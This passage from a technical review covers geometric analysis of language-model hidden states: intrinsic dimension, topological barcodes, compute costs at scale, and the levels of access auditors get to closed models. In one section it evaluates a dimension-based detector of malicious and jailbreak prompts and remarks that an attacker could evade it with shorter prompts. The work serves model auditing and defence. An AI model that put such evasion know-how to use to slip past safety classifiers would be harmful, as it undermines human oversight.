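Valeriani and colleagues applied the two-neighbour estimator in 2023 to transformers for proteins and images. In three protein models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters, the intrinsic dimension rose to peaks of about 20, 25 and 32 in the first third of the layers. It then fell to between 5 and 7 and stayed there for most of the network before rising again at the end. The image models peaked at 25, 28 and 32, and the two larger ones had a second, shallower peak. The image model that the researchers tracked during training started with roughly the same dimension in every layer. The layers just after the first peak were best at grouping related proteins and images of the same kind of object.

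Intrinsic dimension also peaks in language models, but the peak seems to play a different role. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, studied five open-weight models, each with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and vectors of length 4,096. They built prompt clouds from 10,000 sequences of 20 words each, taken from books, Wikipedia and a mixed collection called the Pile. The dimension was high from about layer 6 or 7 to layer 20 in four of the models, and from layer 17 to 23 in Meta's OPT. Shuffling the words removed the peak. In Pythia, whose developers published its training checkpoints, the peak grew during training.

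Cheng and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the hidden states of each layer. Around the start of the peak, the classifiers became worse at recovering superficial facts, such as sentence length. Within the peak, they reached or came close to their best accuracy at detecting swapped words and words that made no sense in context. Both changes came later in OPT, where the peak also came later. This is better evidence for a connection than if the peak and the changes had occurred at the same depth in every model. The accuracy of classifiers for film-review sentiment and toxic comments also levelled off within the peak.

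In Valeriani and colleagues' models, by contrast, the most meaningful layers came after the dimension fell. Cheng and colleagues think the methods may partly explain the difference, because the earlier study averaged all the vectors of a sequence and judged layers by nearest neighbours. So an auditor can't assume that a peak or a valley in dimension marks the layer with the most useful information.

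Cheng and colleagues also compared the peaks with average surprisal, the logarithm of perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Across the 15 combinations of model and text collection, surprisal tended to be lower when the peak came earlier (rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.01). It also tended to be lower when the peak was higher, but the evidence for this was weaker (−0.46, p = 0.09). The 15 combinations include only five models, so one unusual model, such as OPT with its late peak, could account for much of the result.

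### Dimension and surprise in a single prompt

The relationship is reversed for the token clouds of single prompts. Viswanathan and colleagues found that texts whose token clouds had a higher intrinsic dimension also had higher average surprisal. They saw this in all four models they tested, starting in the early layers.

The opposite signs are compatible because Cheng and colleagues compared models, while Viswanathan and colleagues compared texts within one model. A model that distinguishes more properties of texts may both spread the hidden states of their last tokens over more directions and predict better. Within one model, the tokens of a coherent text share a subject, so their hidden states vary in fewer directions, while an incoherent text is more varied and harder to predict. A high intrinsic dimension alone therefore isn't evidence that a model is good or bad.

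Viswanathan and colleagues explain the correlation through the last layer. The logits are a linear function of the final hidden states, and in Llama 3 8B the logarithms of the two dimensions had a correlation of 0.98. The logarithm of the logits' dimension in turn had a correlation of 0.6 with the average entropy of the model's predictions, which is almost equal to average surprisal over a long text. In a simplified case where every way of dividing the probability among D tokens is equally likely, the expected entropy is

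$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{D}$$

In the example, uncertainty rises with dimension, from 1.93 for D = 10 to 2.60 for D = 20, but D is both the dimension and the number of possible next tokens, so the connection follows from the setup. The researchers acknowledge that they have no general proof for real logits. A correlation of 0.6 leaves 64% of the variance unexplained. An auditor who wants to know how uncertain a model is should compute the entropy directly.

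### Multiple-choice answers

Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, looked for the layer at which a model's answer is settled. They gave multiple-choice questions to 28 open-weight models. At each layer, they measured the intrinsic dimension of the last token's hidden states and, separately, of the feed-forward component's outputs. They also multiplied each layer's hidden state by the matrix that normally produces the logits, which gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

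The estimates were between 5 and 37, compared with vector lengths of 768 to 4,096. The dimension of the feed-forward outputs typically rose to a peak in the middle layers and then fell, while the dimension of the hidden states changed more smoothly. On science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a standard exam-style test, the sharpest rise in accuracy always followed the peak. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered the dimension in the last layer.

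Part of the early rise in intrinsic dimension may come from the prompt format. If every prompt ends with the same words, as multiple-choice prompts usually do, the last token has the same embedding for every question. All the points therefore coincide before the first layer, and they can separate only as attention brings in information from the question. The fact that the peak comes before the answer forms is also weak evidence, because any measure that peaks halfway through a model will tend to precede an answer that forms near the end.

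The pattern was different when Pythia models did arithmetic without answer options. In the larger models, accuracy began to rise after a low point in the dimension, not a peak. Joshi and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. They also tested whether the last layer's dimension could serve as a proxy for accuracy. In the Llama family, they found only a weak and variable correlation, which disappeared when they considered only models that performed above the baseline.

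### A reasoning study that measures span

In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) reports a 45% "collapse" in the dimension of legal reasoning between Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The models wrote out more than 25,000 chains of reasoning, and Anderson recorded last-layer hidden states along each one. The 45% is the drop in the number of principal components that hold 95% of the variance, which measures linear span. The nearest-neighbour estimate of dimension stayed at about 20 to 25 in every condition, though one passage in the paper gives the range as 15 to 25.

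Both numbers describe the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. The collapse therefore concerns how the models represent legal questions at that point. The "ratio" in this table divides that count by a typical count for the hidden states within one chain:

| Domain | Questions | Components, 8B | Components, 70B | Ratio, 8B | Ratio, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
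| Law | 5,000 | 501 | 274 | 9.82 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 7,473 | 501 | 501 | 9.82 | 9.82 |
| Science | 500 | 237 | 235 | 4.65 | 1.03 |
| Code | 164 | 115 | 92 | 1.12 | 1.10 |

Three conditions have exactly 501 components. For those three and for science at 8B, dividing the number of components by the ratio gives 51 within a chain. A program would return exactly these values if it examined only the first 500 components, or the first 50 within a chain, never reached 95% and added one. If that happened, 501 means "more than 500", and the lack of change in mathematics is uninformative. The count within a chain for law at 70B is about 280, which is above 50, so the two law measurements may not have used the same limit.

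Sample size is another problem, because 164 points can span at most 163 dimensions once their mean has been subtracted. Anderson describes code as the most compact domain, but code also has by far the fewest questions. Anderson acknowledges that differences between datasets may explain part of the results.

### Is it really dimension?

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* argues that these estimators do not track the true dimension at all. Its first objection is that they are biased. On samples of 5,000 points from balls of known dimension, the two-neighbour estimator underestimated the dimension, and by more as the dimension increased. In a 50-dimensional ball, more than 99% of the volume lies in the outer tenth of the radius, so nearly every point is close to the edge and its surroundings are not evenly filled. Researchers often respond that the estimates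 are lower bounds and that comparisons between layers remain valid, but this requires the bias to be consistent.

The second objection is a proof that the true dimension cannot rise from layer to layer. A function is Lipschitz if, for some constant L, it never increases the distance between two points by more than a factor of L. Such a function cannot raise the dimension. It can bend or stretch a line, for example, but cannot turn it into a filled square. Most neural network components are Lipschitz, and standard attention is too if its inputs are bounded. Yet the estimated dimension rises in the early layers of nearly every network.

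This proof is convincing for image networks, where each layer's whole output depends only on the previous layer's whole output. It does not apply to the last token of a prompt, because attention also brings in information from earlier tokens. As a result, the last-token hidden states of prompts with the same ending can start as a single point, with dimension zero, and then spread out. The proof still limits the dimension of all the tokens' hidden states taken together, which can stay constant while the last token's dimension rises.

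A separate argument does apply to language models. A vocabulary is finite and every prompt has a finite length, so the possible prompts, and therefore their representations, can be numbered one by one. Any set of points that can be numbered this way has dimension zero in the strict mathematical sense, which is defined using ever smaller neighbourhoods. By that definition, every estimate above zero is wrong in every layer, and the definition is useless for comparing layers. Practical estimates describe a coarser scale, set by the distances between the sampled points.

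The paper examines what drives the estimates, using 10,000 Wikipedia prompts and models from the Llama, Mistral and Pythia families. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts. For example, if $r_1$ and $r_2$ go from 10 and 11 to 20 and 21, the estimate from that pair rises from about 10 to 20. The hidden states also became larger, which the paper links to the growing distances. But if both distances simply doubled, to 20 and 22, the estimate would stay the same, so the points must also be spreading in new directions.

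The entropy of the variance directly measures how evenly variance is distributed across directions. It uses the formula for persistent entropy, with each direction's share of the variance in place of each bar's share of the total length. Equal variance in 20 directions gives ln 20, or about 3.0. This entropy rose and fell across the layers much as the dimension estimates did. The paper does not dispute the earlier measurements, but suggests reading them as a sign of how variance is distributed.

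The repeated finding of a peak in the middle layers therefore still holds, and comparisons between clouds of the same size at the same layer of the same model are still valid. But researchers can't conclude that a layer "has 20 dimensions". They should report the entropy alongside the estimate, since the entropy is easier to interpret and may contain most of the same information.

### From layers to behaviour

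The malicious-prompt classifier of Viswanathan and colleagues comes closest to a practical use. Its one clear win over the entropy of the layers' predictions was on the dataset they call Jailbreak, with prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens. A second test, with classifiers for different prompt lengths, gives a less favourable picture. Each cell shows the accuracy from dimension, then from entropy:

| Prompt length in tokens | Malicious | Jailbreak | Attack |
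|---|---|---|---|
| 100–200 | 0.79 / 0.97 | 0.60 / 0.94 | 0.89 / 0.96 |
| 200–300 | 0.85 / 0.98 | 0.68 / 0.93 | 0.89 / 0.97 |
| 300–400 | 0.87 / 0.97 | 0.59 / 0.88 | 0.89 / 0.97 |
| 400–500 | 0.91 / 0.97 | 0.68 / 0.98 | 0.88 / 0.97 |
| 500–600 | 0.97 / 0.92 | none | 0.97 / 0.88 |

Below 500 tokens, entropy outperformed dimension in every comparison, by at least 25 percentage points on Jailbreak. Dimension did better only at 500 to 600 tokens, a range an attacker could avoid by writing a shorter prompt. In the Attack dataset, the harmless examples came from the Pile, a different source from the attacks, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell ordinary documents from instructions.

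Even a perfect score would not show how the model behaves, because the labels mark whether a prompt is malicious, not whether the model complied. On present evidence, a dimension estimate can describe a model's layers or show that an update changed them, but it cannot by itself support a claim about behaviour. The same estimate is associated with better prediction in one comparison and worse prediction in another, and it was not correlated with accuracy among the models that could do the task.

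A fairer test would take harmful requests of equal length, some that the model refused and some that it carried out, and try to predict the outcome from the dimension at a layer chosen in advance. The dimension would have to improve a prediction that already used average surprisal and the entropy of the variance. Cheng and colleagues propose testing this more directly by restricting the dimension of chosen layers while the model runs. If this changed the model's answers in a predictable way, and altering the hidden states by the same amount without reducing their dimension did not change them, the dimension itself would matter to behaviour.

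## The cost of building these graphs at scale

Most of the measurements described so far start by comparing hidden states in pairs, and doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Sayeedi calls exact token graphs "resource-intensive" for the largest models but reports no running times. A step-by-step estimate shows that text length matters much more than model size.

### A short text and a very long one

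Take a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and hidden states of length 8,192, which are the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, and suppose it stores each number in two bytes. This table compares a text of 300 tokens, the longest in Sayeedi's main experiment, with one of a million tokens. It measures arithmetic in multiplications:

| Step | 300 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | 2.1 × 10¹³ | 7.3 × 10¹⁷ |
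| Storing hidden states, one layer | 4.9 MB | 16 GB |
| Storing hidden states, 80 layers | 393 MB | 1.3 TB |
| Number of token pairs | 44,850 | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| Computing all cosines, one layer | 3.7 × 10⁸ | 4.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Storing a yes-or-no edge matrix | 11 KB | 125 GB |
| Number of possible triangles | 4.5 million | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ |

Computing one layer's cosines takes about 0.0018% as much arithmetic as running the model for the short text, and about 0.6% as much for the long text. On a GPU, the type of processor that runs most language models, sustaining 2 × 10¹⁴ multiplications per second, running the model on the long text would take about an hour, and computing that layer's cosines would take another 20 seconds.

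Computing cosines for one layer adds little to a model's arithmetic because attention in every layer already compares each token with every earlier one. The attention heads multiply a vector for the current token, called the query, by a vector for each earlier token, called the key. In Llama 3 70B, the queries of all the heads in a layer together have 8,192 entries, so scoring one pair of tokens takes 8,192 multiplications. A cosine takes the same number once the hidden states have been scaled to length 1. The layer then uses another 8,192 multiplications per pair to mix in information from the earlier tokens. One layer's cosines therefore take half as many multiplications as that layer's attention, and they add at most 1/160 to the arithmetic of an 80-layer model. Computing cosines for all 80 layers adds at most half.

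This limit holds when every layer attends to the whole text. Some models restrict many of their layers to nearby tokens to save compute, and for those models building the graph takes more compute relative to running the model.

Building the graph takes less computation relative to running the model as models get larger. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose hidden states have length 1,536, computing the cosines for a 300-token text takes about 1/6,500 as much arithmetic as running the model. Llama 3 70B has about 46 times as many parameters, but each of its cosines takes only 5.3 times as much arithmetic. Sayeedi's warning is therefore wrong for texts as short as those in the paper. It is more justified for very long texts, mainly because of memory.

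### Storing and searching the graph

An auditor who picks one layer in advance needs 16 GB for the hidden states of a million tokens instead of 1.3 TB. The 125 GB edge matrix is often unnecessary. To find which tokens are connected at a fixed τ, a program can give each token a cluster label, compute the cosines in blocks, and merge two tokens' clusters whenever their cosine exceeds τ, without storing the cosines. The labels for a million tokens take about 4 MB.

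Counting hops requires the edges themselves. If each token has six neighbours on average, a list of all neighbours takes only 24 MB, and a breadth-first search has to go through only three million edges. If anisotropy from a shared vector pushes nearly all cosines above τ, the graph becomes meaningless and the list grows to about 4 TB, which is larger than the edge matrix.

The average path length over all pairs is harder to compute, because it requires a separate search from every token. Searching from 1,000 randomly chosen tokens gives a good estimate with a thousandth of the work.

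Attention graphs need far more memory. Llama 3 70B has 64 heads per layer, so the attention weights of one layer for a million tokens would take up about 64 TB. Ordinary software avoids this by computing the weights in blocks and discarding them, but an auditor who wants the graph has to keep some of them. Samaga and colleagues keep only the strongest of the averaged weights, but they still name the computation that persistent homology requires on long texts as the main limitation of HalluZig. They also found that the first 70% of the layers gave more than 98% of the F1 score achieved with all of them, so an auditor could skip the rest.

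For prompt clouds, running the model usually takes the most time, since every point requires a separate prompt. Running 4,096 prompts of 500 tokens each would take about 12 minutes of processor time at the rate assumed above. Their hidden states at one layer take up only 67 MB, and computing all the cosines takes a fraction of a second.

### Why loops cost more than clusters

A program can find when clusters merge by looking only at edges. Zhang, Xiao and Wang (2020), in *GPU-Accelerated Computation of Vietoris-Rips Persistence Barcodes*, report that this takes roughly N² steps for N points and that no equally fast method is known for loops. A loop ends when filled triangles cover it, so the program has to consider triangles as well. A cloud of 4,096 points has 8.4 million edges and 11 billion triangles. Fay and colleagues, who used clouds of that size, describe the computation as growing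 quadratically, which is correct for edges but not for triangles, whose number grows about eightfold when the number of points doubles.

The square from the discussion of barcodes shows what the program does with them. Call its corners A, B, C and D. The sides AB, BC, CD and DA appear in that order at distance 1, and the diagonals AC and BD appear at 1.41. The standard algorithm lists each triangle's edges and looks for the one that appeared last:

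1. Triangle ABC has the edges AB, BC and AC. The last to appear was AC, so the algorithm pairs the triangle with AC. This pair represents a loop that begins and ends at 1.41, so it has no length and the barcode omits it.
2. Triangle ACD has the edges CD, DA and AC. Its last edge is also AC, which already has a partner. The algorithm therefore combines the two lists and cancels AC, which they share.
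3. The combined list contains AB, BC, CD and DA, the outline of the square. Its last edge is DA, so the loop that began with DA at distance 1 ends with triangle ACD at 1.41.

In a large cloud, one triangle may require a long chain of such combinations. Graf, Pellizzoni and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Flood Complex* that, in the worst case, the time grows with the cube of the number of edges, triangles and other pieces. For 10¹⁰ triangles, that would be about 10³⁰ steps.

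*Ripser* (Bauer, 2019) describes software that saves memory by organising the calculation by edges and generating triangles only when it needs them. At eight bytes per entry, a list of edges for 4,096 points takes 67 MB, while a list of triangles would take 92 GB. Bauer originally aimed to save memory even if that made the program slower, but it also turned out to be faster, because a modern processor can recompute a triangle more quickly than it can fetch one from memory.

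Ripser also takes advantage of "apparent pairs", which it can identify without combining any lists. AC and ABC are an example, because AC is the last edge of ABC and ABC is the first triangle to contain AC. In six test datasets, Zhang and colleagues found that apparent pairs made up 98.6 to 99.98% of all pairs. Checking one candidate doesn't depend on the others, so their program, Ripser++, checks many at once on a GPU and leaves the remaining work to an ordinary processor. They measured these times on an Nvidia V100 with 32 GB of memory:

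| Points | Highest dimension | Ripser | Ripser++ | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 3 | 37.0 s | 2.4 s | 2.9 GB |
| 297 | 3 | 228.6 s | 7.3 s | 16.8 GB |
| 1,000 | 2 | 49.0 s | 5.8 s | 8.8 GB |
| 1,088 | 2 | 147.2 s | 7.1 s | 11.4 GB |
| 4,096, short edges only | 3 | 64.2 s | 11.6 s | 18.8 GB |

Loops have dimension 1 and hollow cavities have dimension 2. All of these runs therefore computed more than Fay and colleagues needed, and a barcode of only clusters and loops for the same points would take less time. Running time also depends on things other than the number of points. Ripser took three times as long for a cloud of 1,088 points as for a cloud of 1,000 from a different source.

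Both programs also stop early without changing the result. Once some point lies within the current distance of every other point, no loops remain and none can form later. The smallest such distance is called the enclosing radius, and longer edges can be ignored. A token with a massive activation can prevent this saving because it lies far from all the others. The enclosing radius must be at least the distance from that token to its nearest neighbour, which may exceed every distance between ordinary tokens. Leaving such tokens out makes the calculation faster and easier to interpret.

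None of this makes a million-token cloud feasible. Even at 10¹¹ triangles per second, listing them all once would take 19 days.

### Using fewer points

The simplest way to reduce the computation is to draw random subsets, compute a barcode for each and average the results, as Fay and colleagues did. Going from a million points to 4,096 reduces the number of triangles by a factor of about 15 million. Fay and colleagues cite proofs that, under mild assumptions about the sampling, such barcodes approach the whole population's barcode at a known rate as the samples grow.

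But a sample can't show structure smaller than the gaps between its points. Smaller samples have wider gaps, which also lengthen the cluster bars. In a cloud with an intrinsic dimension of 10, keeping one point in 244 makes the nearest neighbour about 1.7 times as far away (244^(1/10)). An auditor should therefore compare only samples of the same size.

Subsampling can't reliably show whether a particular name in an answer connects to its source. Even if the auditor keeps both names, each token on the path between them has only a 0.4% chance of being in a sample of 4,096 tokens from a million, so most real paths would disappear.

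Landmark methods choose the points more carefully. Farthest-point sampling starts with one point and repeatedly adds the point farthest from those already chosen. If every point in the cloud is within distance r of a landmark, a standard theorem guarantees that the ends of every bar longer than 4r move by at most 2r, though shorter bars may vanish. Choosing 4,096 landmarks from a million tokens takes less than 1% of the arithmetic needed to compute all pairwise distances.

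The guarantee is weak for hidden states, because the number of landmarks needed grows exponentially with intrinsic dimension. In a cloud of dimension 10, halving r takes about 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as many landmarks. Farthest-point sampling also picks outliers early, so tokens with massive activations would be among the first landmarks.

A witness complex uses the remaining points to determine which landmarks to join. It adds an edge or triangle when another point, the witness, is close enough to all of its corners. According to Graf and colleagues, this method can still lose small features and depends on a distance cut-off that is hard to set. One version they tried took more than 20 minutes with 100 landmarks and a million witnesses.

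The Flood complex, a recent method, divides the space between selected points, called landmarks, into triangles and tetrahedra. Balls then grow around every point in the full cloud, and each piece enters the filtration when the balls cover it completely. The timing therefore depends on all the points, not just the landmarks.

Graf and colleagues tested the Flood complex on blocks of a million points in three dimensions, where the task was to tell whether a block had 10 or 20 holes. With 2,000 landmarks, the Flood complex took 1.1 seconds per block and led to 98% accuracy. An exact method that used all the points took 134 seconds and reached 94%, and a random subset of 20,000 points took 1.8 seconds and reached 85%. The exact barcodes may have done worse because they were so large that converting them into a fixed list of numbers lost useful detail.

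An auditor can't apply this method directly to hidden states. Dividing a d-dimensional space into such pieces can produce on the order of n^(d/2) pieces for n landmarks, which is far too many to compute when d = 8,192. The speed tests covered only two to five dimensions, and the proof that the barcode stays close to the exact one covers only points in a plane. Projecting hidden states to three dimensions would make the method usable, but token clouds have intrinsic dimensions of around 10, so the projection would distort the shape the auditor wants to measure.

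Sparse Rips complexes start with all the points and drop redundant ones as the distance grows, since coarse structure requires fewer points. They guarantee that the beginning and end of each bar are correct to within a chosen factor, such as 1.1. For a fixed intrinsic dimension, their size grows linearly with the number of points, but the constant factor can be enormous in high dimensions. Graf and colleagues found them impractical even for their large three-dimensional point clouds.

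An error factor of 1.1 would also be too coarse for the short-lived loops in Fay and colleagues' test of competition attacks. Their median end was only about 3% above their median beginning, so many of them could be lost without violating the guarantee.

### Comparing fewer pairs

Approximate nearest-neighbour methods keep every token but skip most comparisons. Many sort the hidden states into groups and compare each token only with those in nearby groups. With 1,000 groups of 1,000 tokens, comparing a token with all the group centres and the members of the ten nearest groups takes 11,000 comparisons. An exact calculation averages 500,000 per token. The approximate search usually works well, but it may miss some neighbours.

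Locality-sensitive hashing does offer a guarantee. One version draws random planes through the origin and compares two tokens only if they lie on the same side of all the planes in a set. If the angle between two hidden states is θ degrees, they are on the same side of one random plane with probability 1 − θ/180. With 20 sets of ten planes each, the probability that the program compares them at least once is

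$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{\theta}{180}\right)^{10}\right)^{20}$$

The program has about a 90% chance of comparing two tokens whose cosine is 0.81, but only a 2% chance if their cosine is 0. If unrelated tokens are at right angles, it therefore skips nearly all the useless comparisons. Anisotropy removes most of that advantage. Parupudi found an average cosine of about 0.75 between random sentences in Qwen2.5-1.5B. At 0.75, the probability is 78%, so the program would skip only about a fifth of the comparisons. Subtracting a corpus mean first would restore the speed, but it would also change the cosines and therefore the graph.

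An approximate search that computes the exact cosine for every pair it compares can miss real edges but never adds false ones. If it misses 10% of edges at random, a five-hop path has a 59% chance of surviving. An auditor looking for hallucinations would then get false alarms wherever the missing edges broke the only path. The auditor can avoid these by trusting any path the approximate search finds and running an exact search when it finds none.

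### An exact answer without loops

An auditor who needs only the clusters doesn't need an approximation, because the minimum spanning tree gives every cluster bar exactly. Otakar Borůvka's algorithm for building the tree suits GPUs. In each round, the program finds the shortest edge leading out of each cluster and adds those edges to the tree. The number of clusters falls by at least half each round, so a million tokens take at most 20 rounds. If the program recomputes all the distances in every round, it never has to store the edge matrix, and the arithmetic takes about seven minutes at the rate assumed above.

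The same tree gives the connectivity of the token graph at every threshold. For hidden states scaled to length 1, the shortest edges are those with the highest cosines. Two tokens are therefore connected exactly when τ is below the lowest cosine on the tree path between them. In the earlier four-token example, the lowest cosine on the path from A to D is 0.80, between C and D. Sayeedi's sweep over nine thresholds would need only one tree per text and layer. The hallucination test could also use the path's lowest cosine as a score, without choosing a threshold.

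The tree loses the graph's loops. It also loses the hop counts, since the shortest path in the full graph may use edges that the tree leaves out. Losing the hop counts may not matter much, because the reported hallucination score was close to what connectivity alone would give.

HalluZig makes a different compromise by keeping loops but leaving out filled triangles. In a graph with E edges, N tokens and C clusters, the number of independent loops is E − N + C. Computing this takes little time, but the count depends heavily on the number of edges. If a program keeps the strongest 10% of the 499,500 pairs in a 1,000-token text and the graph is connected, it will always find 48,951 loops, whatever the text is about. In that case, only changes in the loops between layers can carry information.

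### What faster hardware can change

GPU software is the only one of these savings that leaves the barcode unchanged. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Ripser++ was 5.5 to 31 times faster than Ripser. *Computing and Learning on Combinatorial Data* (2025) reports that HYPHA, a program that divides the work between a GPU and ordinary processors, was up to 116 times faster than the standard algorithm. HYPHA was at most about 2.3 times faster than the best existing parallel programs.

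Even a large speed-up allows only modestly longer texts. If the work grows in proportion to the number of triangles, a program that runs 31 times faster can handle only about three times as many points in the same time.

Some of the newest software is fast because it relies on structure that hidden states lack. *GPU-Accelerated Computation of Persistent Homology for Topological Analysis of Image Data* (2026) presents a method that splits two- or three-dimensional greyscale images into blocks and processes them independently, with one GPU thread for each grid point. This works because each point in an image has a few fixed neighbours. In a token cloud, any two tokens may be neighbours, so there is no obvious way to divide the cloud into independent blocks.

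### What an auditor could afford

Continuous monitoring has to keep up with every request, while a one-off audit can spend hours on a chosen set of texts. For a single layer of an 80-layer model, the estimates suggest the following:

| Measurement | Work grows with | Continuous monitoring | One-off audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | N | Any length | Any length |
| Connectivity at a fixed τ | N² | Any length, if memory allows | Any length |
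| Cluster bars, two-neighbour dimension | N² | Up to tens of thousands of tokens | Up to about a million tokens |
| Loops with filled triangles | N³ or more | Short texts or a sample of requests | Up to several thousand points |

Monitoring connectivity takes little compute because the hidden states of earlier tokens don't change when the model adds a new one. The program only has to compare the new token with the earlier ones and merge clusters where necessary. It also has to store the earlier tokens' hidden states, which take 164 MB for a conversation of 10,000 tokens and 16 GB for a million. That is about 5% of the 328 GB that a model with Llama 3 70B's dimensions would already use to store the keys and values for a million tokens.

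Computing exact loops for an entire million-token cloud is infeasible for both purposes, as is building a separate attention graph for every head. An auditor could still study loops in samples from a text that long, but would miss any structure that the samples don't capture.

These figures are for a single measurement, but a sound audit also needs null models. Comparing one long text with 1,000 random clouds of the same size would raise the time needed to compute the cosines from 20 seconds to more than five hours. For a 300-token text, all 1,000 comparisons would still take less than 2% of the arithmetic needed to run the language model once.

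## Levels of access to a closed model

Most of the geometric measurements take little computing power on short texts. The harder problem with a closed model is that they are all computed from numbers that stay on the developer's servers. What an outside auditor can measure therefore depends on the access the developer grants. The usual names for the levels of access come from software testing.

### Five kinds of access

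Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define five kinds:

- With black-box access, the auditor writes inputs, sends them to the system and studies the outputs.
- With grey-box access, the auditor also sees some internal information, such as input embeddings, inner activations or the probabilities of possible next tokens.
- With de facto white-box access, the auditor can run any analysis on the model indirectly, for example through an interface, but cannot copy its weights.
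- With white-box access, the auditor has the weights, activations and gradients, and can fine-tune the model, which means training it further. Gradients are numbers that show how a small change to an input or a weight would change the output.
- With outside-the-box access, the auditor learns how the developer built and uses the system, from sources such as code, training data and internal test results.

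Outside-the-box access is separate from the other levels, so an auditor could read all of a developer's documents without being able to prompt the model.

The term "grey-box" is too vague to be much use for auditing geometry. Its definition includes hidden states, because they are a kind of inner activation. But Casper and colleagues list interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, as possible only with de facto white-box access or above. An auditor promised grey-box access might get hidden states from every layer, or just the probability of each word in the answer.

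### Levels that combine access, information and time

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three access levels for testing whether models can, for example, help with cyberattacks. Each level covers access to the model, information about it and the time allowed:

- AL1 gives evaluators black-box access, basic information and at least 20 business days. It includes versions of the model without safety training.
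- AL2 adds log-probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data and the responses of safety filters.
- AL3 adds full access to activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with a custom training objective, and more than 20 business days.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues believe these levels match three standards in the code: current best practice (AL1), the state of the art (AL2) and something more innovative (AL3).

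Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, which depends only partly on access. AAL-1 takes a few weeks to a few months and relies mainly on black-box testing. AAL-2 takes months and adds grey-box access, internal documents and staff interviews. AAL-3 involves white-box access over several years, and AAL-4 is continuous verification meant to catch even deliberate deception by the developer. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for now.

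The three papers use the same words but draw the boundaries in different places:

| What the auditor gets | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | Grey-box | Grey-box, from AL2 | Grey-box |
| Some hidden states | Grey-box | Grey-box, but in no level below AL3 | Grey-box |
| All hidden states | White-box or de facto white-box | White-box, AL3 | White-box |
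| Fine-tuning | White-box or de facto white-box | Grey-box with custom data, white-box with a custom objective | Outside-the-box |

Charnock and colleagues count access to the chain of thought, the reasoning text that some models write before answering, as black-box access. Brundage and colleagues define it as grey-box but still include it in AAL-1. Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their access and methods. For geometric work, it would be useful for auditors to list the layers, tokens and texts for which they received hidden states.

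### What each measurement needs

None of the six main measurements requires weights or gradients, and none is possible with text or log-probabilities alone:

| Measurement | Internal data needed | Least access |
|---|---|---|
| Token proximity graph | Hidden states of every token in a text at one layer, or all the cosines between them | Grey-box, if it includes hidden states or cosines |
| Barcode of a token cloud | The same hidden states, or all the distances between them | Grey-box, if it includes hidden states or distances |
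| Barcode of a prompt cloud | Last-token hidden states of many prompts at one layer, or all the distances between them | Grey-box, as for a token cloud, with a high limit on queries |
| Attention graph | Attention weights between tokens, for each head or averaged over a layer's heads | Grey-box, if it includes attention weights |
| Intrinsic dimension | Distances from each point to its nearest neighbours | Grey-box, if it includes hidden states or these distances |
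| Linear probe | Hidden states of labelled examples for training, then one score per new example | Grey-box, if it includes hidden states |

In Charnock and colleagues' scheme, an auditor would have to request AL3 access to get any of these data, although AL3 also includes gradients and custom fine-tuning that the measurements don't require. A request for hidden states from a few layers, on texts the auditor supplies, falls between AL2 and AL3.

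A developer could return distances or cosines instead of hidden states, but the full set of distances would still reveal the exact shape of the cloud of vectors, though not its position, rotation or reflection. The two-neighbour estimate of intrinsic dimension needs far less data, only the ratio of each vector's distances to its two nearest neighbours. For 10,000 prompts and vectors of length 8,192, the developer would return 10,000 ratios instead of 82 million coordinates. The auditor would then have to trust that the developer computed the ratios correctly.

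Some of the controls require more access than the measurement itself. To test whether a model depends on a shared direction in its hidden states, the auditor has to change those states while the model runs, which requires at least de facto white-box access. Comparing the model with an untrained network of the same design requires details of the architecture.

An auditor also needs to know which tokens the model processed. Developers often place their own instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text, and a reasoning model may write a chain of thought that the user never sees. Both add points to the token cloud. Without the text of both, an auditor could find a path between a source and an answer but couldn't tell whether it ran through a hidden instruction.

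### What commercial interfaces return

An ordinary customer of a commercial API sends a prompt and gets text back. Some interfaces can also return log-probabilities for each chosen token and for a few alternatives. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* warns that support for optional settings can differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models.

Customers on OpenAI's developer forum report that log-probabilities are among the settings affected. A post in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" and says to expect roughly this from the GPT-5 series. Another, in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, says the restriction began with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and that gpt-5-chat, a non-reasoning variant, doesn't return log-probabilities either. These are customers' accounts,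 and OpenAI can change its interface at any time, so an auditor should send a test request to the exact model before planning an audit around log-probabilities.

If the posts are right, customers get less internal information from these models than from some older ones. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's release of log-probabilities in 2023 as one reason for calling AL2 the state of the art. An evaluator may now need a special arrangement to get log-probabilities, which OpenAI once offered more widely. They give only indirect information about the final hidden state.

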